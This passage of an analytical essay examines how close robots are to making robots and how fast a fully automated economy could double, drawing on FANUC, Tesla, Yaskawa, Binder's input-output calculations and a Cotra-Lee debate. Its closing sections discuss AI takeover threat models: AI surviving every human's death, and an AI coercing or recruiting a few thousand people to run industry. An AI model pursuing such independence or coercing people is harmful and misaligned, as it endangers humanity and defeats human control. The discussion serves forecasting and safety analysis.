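robots in total. If a robot works for 100 hours and then takes 10 hours to repair, r is 0.1 and the factory needs 11% more robots. If the repair takes 50 hours, it needs twice as many. If it takes 100 hours or more, the robots can't keep up with their own breakdowns.

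This helps with one of Lee's objections to humanoid robots. He imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, and says it wouldn't be economically viable if it had to go back to the factory each time. But if another robot could replace the motor in eight hours, the repairs would require a fleet only about 5% larger. The bigger problem would be supplying each robot with 52 motors a year. A closed factory would have to make them itself, leaving less capacity to make parts for new robots.

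The formula assumes that robots can do every kind of repair. If they can do only 95% of repairs and people do the rest, a fleet that grows 20-fold needs 20 times as many people. Robots of the same kind can also all fail at once, for example after a faulty software update, and then a person or a machine running different software would have to restart them.

### When the last worker is cheap

A plant might run one shift a day and employ only one person, at $60,000 a year, to clear jams and fix small faults. If a system that could do all of this person's work cost $1 million to develop and install and $50,000 a year to maintain, it would save $10,000 a year and take a century to pay for itself.

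If the plant ran around the clock and needed four such workers, the system would save $190,000 a year and pay for itself in about five years. Only some owners would buy it. It would also have to handle unforeseen problems as well as the workers do, since an hour of lost production in a large plant can cost more than a worker earns in months.

Freitas and Merkle concluded in 2004 that "appropriate automation" was still more cost-effective than total automation. Lee sees the same pattern now. For most tasks, he says, a simple robot that does 90% of the work is cheaper, sturdier and easier to repair than a humanoid, as long as a person puts a box of parts beside it. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and then expand the whole system.

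This makes sense for each company as long as workers are easy to find, but it would make less sense if industry grew until it ran short of them. If the one-shift plant had to pay $600,000 a year to keep its last worker, the same $1 million system would pay for itself in less than two years. Completely unstaffed factories are therefore scarce today mostly because few owners have had a reason to pay for one, and their scarcity is only weak evidence that they are technically impossible.

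### Forty-five years of robots making robots

FANUC expected its 1980 robot plant to produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year with 100 supervisors. Freitas and Merkle report that the company hoped to reach $300 million within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the staff an ordinary machine factory would need for the same output. The plant opened in January 1981 and ran unattended for one or two shifts out of three. It wasn't an economic success, and the company eventually closed it.

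FANUC tried again in 1998 with a new plant, where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a 3D camera and six force sensors to correct for parts that were slightly out of place. Production then grew greatly, and in 2018 Fritz, Seiwert and Reimann reported that about 7,000 robots were leaving the company's factories at Oshino every month. The few supervisors could hardly tell the robots doing the building from the ones being built, so the builders had a green band. The International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750000th robot* later put output at around 8,000 a month, with capacity for 11,000.

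The people who remain mostly deal with problems. The head of FANUC's European business told Controls, Drives & Automation (*Leading by example*, 2021) that some of the company's plants had only a handful of people, and that most of the staff were engineers, who got an alarm on their phones when something went wrong. He was promoting his own products, and the company's plant-by-plant account is more mixed. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots do every step in making the amplifiers that drive its motors, including testing, but people still work alongside robots to assemble machine-tool spindles and the heavy parts of moulding machines.

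A company with an unstaffed production line can also still need many employees. FANUC had 10,113 in March 2025, including those who design, sell and repair its products. Despite automation on the factory floor, that was 60% more than nine years earlier, while sales had risen by only 28%. Sales per employee were about ¥79 million, or roughly half a million dollars. The $1.5 million per person promised in the 1980 plan was in 1980 dollars and counted only people inside the plant.

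Freitas and Merkle list other factories that ran partly or wholly without production workers, and in each case people did the work around the edges:

| Factory | Output | Who remained |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Texas | Keyboards | A few engineers and technicians, plus truck drivers who brought materials and took away products |
| Michelin, France, 1994 | Tyres, in an undisclosed quantity | 50 workers |
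| Haas, California, 2000 | About 600 machine tools a month | A nearly unstaffed second shift in the machine shop, but assembly on one ordinary shift |
| A machine tool company in Leicester | Machined parts | An operator who set up at 6 pm and checked at 9 pm, then left the machines alone until 7 am |

At Haas, machines made parts at night, but people assembled the parts by day. In Leicester, the machines could run alone after the operator left only because someone had set them up beforehand.

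### A Chinese factory for humanoids

Chinese companies now build many "dark factories", which can in principle run with the lights off. In September 2026 the robot maker UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou that promoters describe as robots making robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026) reports that it covers 14,000 square metres and can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, one every ten minutes.

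At that rate, however, 10,000 robots take only about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days. A line that ran day and night all year would make more than 50,000. The planned output therefore suggests a plant working a single shift, although a shortage of parts or customers could also explain it. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, writes only that robots currently "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage, not that they do all of it.

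### Tesla puts people back

Tesla planned an exceptionally automated assembly line for its Model 3 car but had to scale back the automation. The company had hoped to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but at the end of March 2018 it was making about 2,000. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that April that excessive automation had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors, planned to hire hundreds of people a week, and set up a simpler assembly line in a large tent. It reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June.

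Tesla used robots to place fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack, but the robots were bad at picking up the fluffy material. Engineers then tested whether the mats reduced noise, found no difference, and removed them from the car. Eliminating a task can be quicker than automating it, but somebody has to realise that the task is unnecessary.

Tesla's difficulties are good evidence about the robots of 2018, which mostly repeated fixed movements, but not about how robots that can see and adjust would do on the same line. Tesla was also trying to launch a new car and a new way of making it at the same time, so automation wasn't the only cause of the delay.

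Car factories automated the rigid, repetitive work decades ago. Freitas and Merkle quote Nissan's claim that machines did 96% of body assembly at its Zama plant in 1980. Robots in most car plants now weld and paint the body, while people fit much of what goes inside it, such as wiring, hoses, carpets and trim. These parts bend, and many go into corners that are hard to see or reach. A plant's automation percentage therefore depends heavily on whether it covers only body assembly or the whole car.

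### General-purpose robots at work

Yaskawa's new plant provides some of the best evidence from 2026, though its AI robots are industrial arms, not humanoids. IT之家 reports that the plant has about 100 robots, a third of them controlled by AI. An ordinary robot line at Yaskawa could make only two or three kinds of product, while the AI robots can handle 12. When an ordinary robot fails to fasten a screw, it stops and a person has to tighten it, but the AI robots try again and usually don't need help. A Yaskawa executive says the AI robots have doubled productivity.

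Machines do only about 40% of the work of making Yaskawa's robots, and the company's goal is 90%. If those percentages measure human hours, reaching the goal would cut every 60 hours of human work to 10, so the same staff could make six times as many robots. That depends on automating wiring and other complicated assembly.

Humanoid robots have a shorter record. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked ten-hour shifts at BMW's plant in South Carolina, putting sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. They had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and placed over 99% of them correctly. That is about 72 parts an hour, while Figure's target of three parts every 84 seconds works out to nearly 130. Either the robots were slower than planned or they often had to wait for the rest of the line.

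A robot that places 99% of parts correctly could still make about 13 mistakes in a ten-hour shift at the target speed. Figure aimed for no human interventions during a shift, so the robot would have to be much more accurate or correct most of its mistakes itself. The job was also well suited to a robot, since the parts were rigid and arrived in the same place each time.

Yaskawa is developing a humanoid too, for work that its existing robots can't do. IT之家's *日本工业机器人制造商安川电机：AI人形机器人将在2030年正式推出* (2026) reports that the company plans to launch it in 2030, or sooner if customers want it. Humanoids still have a limited ability to learn tasks by themselves, and Yaskawa is working with Fujitsu and Nvidia to improve it.

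### Could better AI solve these problems together?

One sufficiently capable AI could solve many of the obstacles described so far, even though they look like hundreds of separate problems. Cotra thinks that humanoid robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. Programmers had to automate arithmetic and chess separately, but language models picked up many skills at once. She expects general-purpose robots to similarly learn mining, construction and maintenance together.

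If she is right, the order in which companies have automated tasks so far is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. Automating the repair of a rare fault is expensive when engineers have to write a special program for it, but a robot that can read the manual, look at the machine and try a few remedies doesn't need one. The same robot could deal with 500 different faults, and a company that used it at one mine could send copies to every other mine.

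There are early signs of this. In May 2026 FANUC demonstrated a robot that uses Google's Gemini model. According to IT之家, when someone wrote "black bolt" on a piece of paper, the robot picked up the right part without special training for the task. Yaskawa's 12 products per line are another sign. Both examples involve choosing and adjusting, but neither required the robot to repair anything.

Lee accepts that AI may be able to direct all of this work within a decade, but he has doubts, mostly about the machines it would control. A human body can work for decades, heals small injuries and needs little energy, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. When he visited Starship, whose delivery robots drive along pavements, the robots worked well and he thought they were about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger,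 but its robots were still uncommon. He suspects that maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread, and that better AI would help with only part of that.

### The problem of hands

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks touch will hold robots back for longer. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he cites research that found about 17,000 pressure receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Other nerves sense slipping, stretching and vibration, and the muscles sense force.

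In an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. Johansson then numbed her fingertips and had her do it again. She dropped matches, fumbled to turn one the right way round, and took four times as long.

Robots have nothing like this sense of touch, and their hands are crude. Most industrial robots still use suction cups or two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks, none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work.

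Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope that robots will learn dexterity from videos of people using their hands. Brooks argues that these videos leave out the most important information, which is what the hands feel. AI learned to recognise speech and images from huge amounts of data, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures in a form that preserved what people need to understand them. Nobody has done this for touch. People can also teach a robot by steering it by remote control, but they feel little or nothing of what its fingers touch. A colleague of Brooks estimates from videos that the robots are accurate to about one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to start a screw.

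He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Developers usually train them to choose each movement from what their sensors detect at that moment. People seem to follow a plan, such as picking up the match, turning it and striking it, and to adjust each stage by touch.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were only a few years away, as Scientific American reports. Both men have a commercial interest in their forecasts, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's current company makes warehouse robots on wheels.

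Brooks gives a good reason to think that video alone won't be enough, but his ten-year estimate is less convincing because it comes from a rule of thumb about how slowly new robots reach the market. He himself describes a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove to record touch along with movement. If this works, companies could collect such data on a large scale.

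The woman in the match experiment could still do the task with numb fingertips. A robot that took four times as long as a person could do about as much in a 168-hour week as the person does in 40 hours. But the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. A robot with no sense of touch could be much slower than she was.

A factory doesn't necessarily need humanlike hands either. Yaskawa's robots fasten screws reliably without them. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentions the argument that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lasers to their cameras. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs. Changing existing factories this way would be slow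 and expensive, but a self-replicating factory could use such designs from the start, with stiff connectors instead of loose cables and every bolt within a robot's reach. It would still have to buy or make any parts that can't be redesigned this way.

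## How fast could a fully automated industry double in size?

If machines did all the work, growth would depend on how quickly equipment could make more equipment. Binder calculates that an economy using the US production methods of 2017 could double in about a year once it concentrated on making machines, metals and buildings. Shifting today's economy to that focus would take several years.

The calculation assumes that AI and robots can already do every job. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about it in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and a reader who reposted the interview fairly commented that Binder shows such a boom is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

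### The self-reproduction rate

The self-reproduction rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, because von Neumann worked out how to find it. The calculation needs three facts about each industry: what it uses up, what equipment it holds, and how fast that equipment wears out. Leaving out foreign trade, everything the industries make goes to one of four uses:

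x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c.

- **x** lists each industry's output per year.
- **A** records what industries use up per unit of output, such as the steel in a car.
- **D** records what they need per unit of output to replace worn-out equipment.
- **B** records the equipment they hold per unit of yearly output, such as the presses in a car plant.
- **dx/dt** is how fast output is rising, so B(dx/dt) is the new equipment that growth requires.
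- **c** is what people consume.

To find the maximum rate, we set c to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate, λ. The equation becomes

(I − A − D)v = λBv,

where I is the identity matrix and v lists the proportions in which the industries produce. The left side is what remains after the industries have supplied one another and replaced worn-out equipment. The right side is the equipment they need in order to grow. The largest λ that solves the equation is the self-reproduction rate, and the doubling time is 0.693/λ.

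Here is an economy with two industries and no workers:

- A steel mill needs one machine for each ton of steel it makes a year.
- A machine plant needs half a machine for each machine it makes a year, plus 2 tons of steel per machine.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the plant makes m machines a year, the mill must make 2m tons of steel. The mill then holds 2m machines and the plant holds 0.5m, for a total of 2.5m. Of the m machines made each year, 0.25m replace worn-out ones, which leaves 0.75m for growth. The growth rate is 0.75m/2.5m, or 0.3 a year, so the economy doubles every 2.3 years.

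With 100 machines, this economy would keep 80 in the mill and 20 in the plant. It would make 40 machines a year, 30 of which would add to the total.

### What the US tables give

Binder solved the same equation for 398 US industries. He added roads, water systems and public power plants, which the accounts of private equipment leave out. The tables are in dollars, but this doesn't by itself distort the answer, because λ doesn't depend on the unit used to count each good.

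He then replaced all labour with robots and computing. In his model, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it runs almost continuously. Data centres provide the computing that controls the robots and replaces all office workers.

The result depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs. Many plants stand idle at night, so they could make more without new machines. At "emergency utilisation", a benchmark from a Census Bureau survey, plants work around the clock but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. The fastest case allows no stops at all. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the two. In this table, each row includes the costs in the rows above it:

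| | Emergency utilisation: growth per year | Doubling time | No stops: growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Higher mining and fuel costs | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

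The last row comes from a standard economic model of how people weigh spending now against having more later. In Binder's simpler example, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. That figure seems to start from a ten-month doubling time that leaves out mining costs and delays. With both included, that economy would take a little over two years to double.

By Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would cut the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to a year and a half. This doesn't support his claim that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but the difference matters because nobody knows how much computing a robot worker will need, and the plausible range for the estimate he uses spans a factor of 10,000.

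The result doesn't seem limited to the United States. With free labour and current working hours, Binder finds doubling times of 1.0 years for France, 1.4 for Japan and 1.8 for Germany.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

An economy can reach its self-reproduction rate only if its industries are in the right proportions. Suppose the two-industry economy starts with 95 machines in the steel mill and only five in the machine plant. The machine plant makes ten machines a year, just enough to replace the ten that wear out across the economy, so the total doesn't grow. But if all ten new machines go to the machine plant, it will have almost three times as many machines a year later, and the economy will then grow much faster.

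The US economy has a similar imbalance. It makes plenty of consumer goods and services but not much of what industry needs to expand. Binder compares its present output with the mix that would grow fastest:

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth | Increase in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.4 times |
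| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8 times |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1 times |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4 times |

Robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix, and data centres 0.5%.

Binder modelled the change from one mix to the other while keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals can double within months, because the economy makes so little of them now that it can easily redirect enough resources. Of the industries that matter for growth, electricity and other utilities take the longest to double. They are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare capacity elsewhere to redirect, and power stations and grids need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output.

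With no construction delays and nearly everything reinvested, utilities would take 2.4 years to double. If new equipment takes half a year on average to go into service and the economy saves half its output, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and a savings rate of 30%, the first doubling would take nearly seven years. Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling.

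Tearing down existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion worth, but much of it is housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which people are using and which would be of little use in a steelworks.

A simpler calculation shows how the start depends on investment. Suppose a fully automated sector begins with nothing, reinvests all its output, and receives a share s of national output each year from the rest of the economy. If each dollar of yearly output needs κ dollars of equipment, the sector becomes as large as the original economy after

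t = ln(1 + λκ/s) / λ

years. With λ = 0.6 and κ = 3, this takes 4.5 years if s is 13%, which is roughly what the US now invests in physical capital. If s is only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less makes the wait less than three times as long, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output. However, the formula assumes that money can always buy the right equipment, and at the start machine tools would be scarce.

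### Running on electricity

Energy could limit growth even after the economy had shifted its mix of industries. Binder calculated how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything it needs from other industries. Iron and steel take less than three weeks, while solar power takes about 1.6 years at today's costs. The maximum growth rate is the inverse of that time, so an economy that depends on solar power can't grow faster than roughly 0.64 a year, even if it can build everything else instantly.

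Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but not for long. Binder estimates that building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment per unit of output, the self-reproduction rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. If it needed 20 times as much, the rate would fall to 0.23. There is enough coal, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

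He therefore also modelled an economy that runs entirely on electricity. At the costs he projects for 2030, the rate is 0.45 with solar panels and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, not counting construction delays. With the delays from his main estimate, such an economy would double in roughly 1.6 to 1.7 years if none of its output were consumed.

This makes the figure of 0.59 look too high for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels. The calculation behind it accounts for both ore depletion and the change of energy source by doubling the equipment needed for mining and oil extraction, which lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. Binder's more detailed model of electrification lowers it much further, and Binder acknowledges that an electrified economy would have a doubling time closer to two years than one. Even that may be optimistic for solar power, because the model includes only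 four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply.

Better technology could change this. Today's solar panels contain a lot of glass and metal so that they can survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder sketched a much lighter system that would last one year and generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 km of power lines. Counting the factories that make the system and the time needed to build them, it could double in about 16 days. It would need perovskite tandem cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale. The sketch is good evidence that physics allows energy supply to double in less than a year. It is weaker evidence about the whole economy, because robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels.

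### Why the methods of 1947 would copy themselves faster

Suppose the steel mill in the two-industry economy buys labour-saving machinery, so that it has two machines for each ton of yearly output instead of one. This can be a good investment if workers are scarce. But the economy now needs 4.5 machines for each machine it makes per year, so its self-reproduction rate drops from 0.30 to 0.12 and its doubling time rises from 2.3 years to 5.7.

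Binder applied his method to older US tables and found that, if labour were free, an economy using the methods of 1947 would double in less than half the time needed by one using the methods of 2017. Over those decades, companies added machines to save on wages. This let each worker make more, but each unit of output required more equipment.

Automation that saves labour can therefore slow self-replication. As long as production needs people, labour-saving machinery is worth having because it lets the same workforce produce more. Once robots do everything, such machinery is worthwhile only if it takes less to build than the robots it replaces. Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replace, so many factories would do better with more robots and fewer specialised machines.

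An automated economy couldn't just return to the production methods of 1947, because they included none for making a robot or a chip. Binder found that 97 of 398 goods had changed little enough to compare across years. For each of these, a computer chose the best method from five years between 1947 and 2017. It chose methods from the oldest tables for many basic industrial goods and from 1987 for most machinery. Using only the goods he could compare most reliably, such as those measured in tons or kilowatt-hours, and leaving out equipment that exists only for human workers, he got a rate of 1.12 a year. With all 97 goods and several other improvements, the rate was 1.69 to 1.84.

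One of those improvements is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so the machine does almost all of its work when it is a negligible part of industry. Suppose the machines in the two-industry economy took half as much steel and work to build but lasted four years instead of ten. They would need more of both per year of service, but the self-reproduction rate would rise from 0.30 to 0.55 because the same inputs would build twice as many machines.

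Binder also calculated the effect of improving 2017 methods without borrowing from the past. Removing offices and other things that only people need would raise the self-reproduction rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Better management, cheaper equipment and greater use of robot labour would bring it to about 1.3 or 1.4. Taking all these calculations together, he puts the rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means a doubling time of four to eight months.

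This range is much less reliable than the estimate of about a year. The saving on offices is hard to dispute, but the limits on how far engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. Binder also assumes that permits and other regulation take no time, and he hasn't recalculated the effect of declining ore quality.

### A second estimate of one year

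In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at about a year, by two much simpler methods.

The first estimate compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital (the essay prints billions by mistake). If all of that added value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. The factories would have to pay for robots, but they could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think AI management might make them two to four times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore shorten the estimate to a year or less.

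This estimate leaves out the power stations, mines and roads that manufacturers depend on, which would also have to grow, but Binder's tables include them. The agreement between the two estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the method.

Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

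But a robot that earns its price in five months can't necessarily build another in five months, because it also needs a factory. Today's price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which the owner may spread over ten years. If the number of factories has to double every year, each robot has to cover about ten times as much of that cost. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers whose pay is part of the price. They trust this method less than the first, and they give their conclusion as "on the order of a year" in the main text but as a few years in the appendix.

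### From a year to a few days

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be far quicker, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them. If robots became twice as easy to make, the number of robots could grow twice as fast. Past data suggest that costs across the economy halve after about three doublings of production. Computer chip costs halve after only a fifth of a doubling, while costs for some chemicals and energy technologies halve after ten. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robot costs will halve after between one and five doublings.

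Suppose it takes three. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take half a year each, and the next three take a quarter of a year each. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds six years:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6.

Something other than learning has to stop this acceleration, and Davidson and Hadshar think it will be energy. If robots used as much power as a human body, about 100 watts, then 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 100 trillion of them. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, so there is room for about 30 doublings. After those doublings, the doubling time would have fallen by a factor of about 1,000, to a few hours.

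One estimate puts the shortest physically possible doubling time at days or weeks, based on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day and rats in about six weeks. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas a robot economy would have to start from ore.

The bigger weakness is that most industrial equipment is an older technology than humanoid robots. People have already been improving mines, steelworks and power stations for a century or more. The world's energy use could double only about nine times before it reached the same 5% of sunlight. If costs halved every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to six or seven weeks. If they halved only every ten doublings, it would fall to about half a year. Davidson and Hadshar name slower learning in factories and infrastructure as one big uncertainty in their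 calculation.

### Waiting for buildings

A factory that takes a year to build ties up steel and machines that could have been making more machines. If new equipment goes into service τ years after the economy makes it, an economy growing at rate λ will be e^(λτ) times as large by then, so it has to set aside that much more equipment for each unit of growth today. In the two-industry economy, the equation for the growth rate becomes

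λe^(λτ) = 0.3.

With a delay of one year, λ falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and the doubling time rises from 2.3 years to 2.9.

Delays matter more when growth is faster. If each machine could make ten times as much and a tenth of them still wore out each year, the right side of the equation would be 3.9 instead of 0.3. Growth would be 13 times as fast with no delay, but only about five times as fast with a one-year delay. This is another reason to doubt that the economy could go from doubling every year to doubling every few days just by making machines more productive.

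Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and a six-month delay means the building takes a year. That is reasonable, since most factories take one to two years and Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. One month for equipment is more optimistic, because some specialised machines take over a year to arrive. If equipment also took six months, the growth rate before mining costs would be 0.58 instead of about 0.66. If buildings also had a two-year delay, it would be 0.46, and industry would still double in a year and a half.

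### Copper and other ores

Miners take the best ores first. The copper ore they dig contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now, so each ton of copper takes four times as much rock as it did then. Von Neumann's model of growth, by contrast, had no limit on land or other natural resources, according to the HET Website, and growth in it could go on forever.

Almost all the copper people have ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use, so an economy with twice as much equipment would need roughly another 800 million. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37% copper. For an economy five times today's size, it would contain 0.25%, and mining would need twice as much equipment per ton. At ten times today's size, the grade would be near 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains but sits inside ordinary rock, and extracting it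 could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

At first, poorer ores would hardly slow growth. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. The quantity of metal available is a more serious problem. After little more than three doublings, the economy would be ten times as large and would need about 8 billion tons of copper in total if it used copper as today's economy does. Geologists estimate the world's copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion tons.

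Binder proposes replacing copper with aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors that use it would be about 1.3 times as large. This is convincing for copper, but the economy would have to change its production methods well before it had grown tenfold. Iron is plentiful, and even the poorest ores in use contain about half as much iron as the best.

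### What an average can hide

The economy is divided into 398 industries, but the equipment data cover only about 70 groups of them. Each industry is assigned its group's average, so an aluminium smelter is treated as having as much equipment per dollar of output as a steel mill.

Averaging industries together doesn't seem to exaggerate growth overall. When Binder used only 45 industries, the US rate with free labour was 0.54 instead of 0.61. But this comparison can't show whether one product would run short, as some of his readers fear advanced chips would.

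Dysprosium is a smaller example. Strong magnets for motors that run hot contain a few percent of this metal. Most of it comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. It is mixed with other rare earths that industry needs much less, so getting enough could mean processing 50 to 100 times its mass in metals from the ore. Binder expects a fast-growing economy to pay for this and throw away the surplus metals. Weaker magnets are another option but would make the motors worse. Neither solution sounds impossible, but we can't tell from the tables how long it would take to open the mines.

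### Who would want so much, and who would allow it?

While the economy grew at its maximum rate, it would mainly make machines, materials and power stations for itself rather than cars for people. This partly answers one of Binder's readers, who asked who would buy a car every other day. Investing in that growth makes sense only if somebody eventually wants what those machines can produce.

For about the first three doublings, somebody would probably want industry to keep growing, since output would still be too low to give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American. Beyond that, growth might depend on rivalry. Binder compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the output of the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would find it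 hard to choose slower growth. The input-output tables provide no evidence for this argument about what governments would do.

Regulation could also slow growth. Moorhouse describes annual doubling as Binder's result "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The tables include what American companies spent on complying with the rules in force in 2017, but they don't account for new rules that governments might write for self-replicating industry.

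The effect of new rules would depend on their form. A permit that takes three years would not necessarily slow steady growth much if companies could apply three years ahead, because no equipment would stand idle while they waited, but a fixed limit on the number of permits issued each year would end exponential growth.

Binder accepts that governments will slow the boom but doubts they could prevent it. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States and China both held back, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and any country that went ahead would soon be far richer.

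His argument is stronger against a permanent worldwide ban than against a delay. A small country that wanted to go ahead would need machine tools, chips and AI systems from the few countries that make them, and those countries could refuse to sell. It would then have to build these industries itself from very little, and its first doublings would take much longer than in the United States.

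## When might industry run without people?

"Full automation" is too vague a milestone for forecasters to recognise if it arrived. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a more exact one. An AI population is self-sufficient if the AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

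Industry without people would be full closure on the scale of an economy. In one way this is easier than building a self-replicating factory, because the system can be as large as world industry and its chip plant doesn't have to fit into 100 tons. The AIs would also inherit everything people left behind, including spare parts and stocks of chips. At first they could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient. But eventually they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. To keep growing, they would also have to find new materials and sources of energy when the old ones ran out.

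The milestone depends on both what AI can do and what companies have installed. An AI that could run every mine would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the mines and there were too few robots to replace them. Cotra expects companies in the AI supply chain to close that gap within about two years, because by then earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the work.

She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

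### Systems that still need some people

A weaker milestone is a system that still needs people, but no more than a set number. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss numbers from a thousand to tens of millions, and Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions. If the number is 10 million, cutting it to 1,000 within ten years would mean halving it every nine months, without reducing the number of AIs. Jones and Tonetti's estimates imply that the share of tasks left to people has halved only every 41 years. Tasks and people are different units, but Cotra's forecast would require automation to go much faster than it has in the past.

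The number of people needed to run industry matters for safety well before it reaches zero. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would depend on the cooperation of a whole society, whereas one that needed a few thousand might manage with people it had coerced or recruited.

What those people have to know also matters. A system that needs 10,000 experienced chip engineers is much more fragile than one that needs 10,000 people of any kind, who could wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI told them. In the second case, AI has replaced human knowledge but not manual labour. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would tolerate it. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also expect AI to direct human labour before machines can replicate without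 it.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

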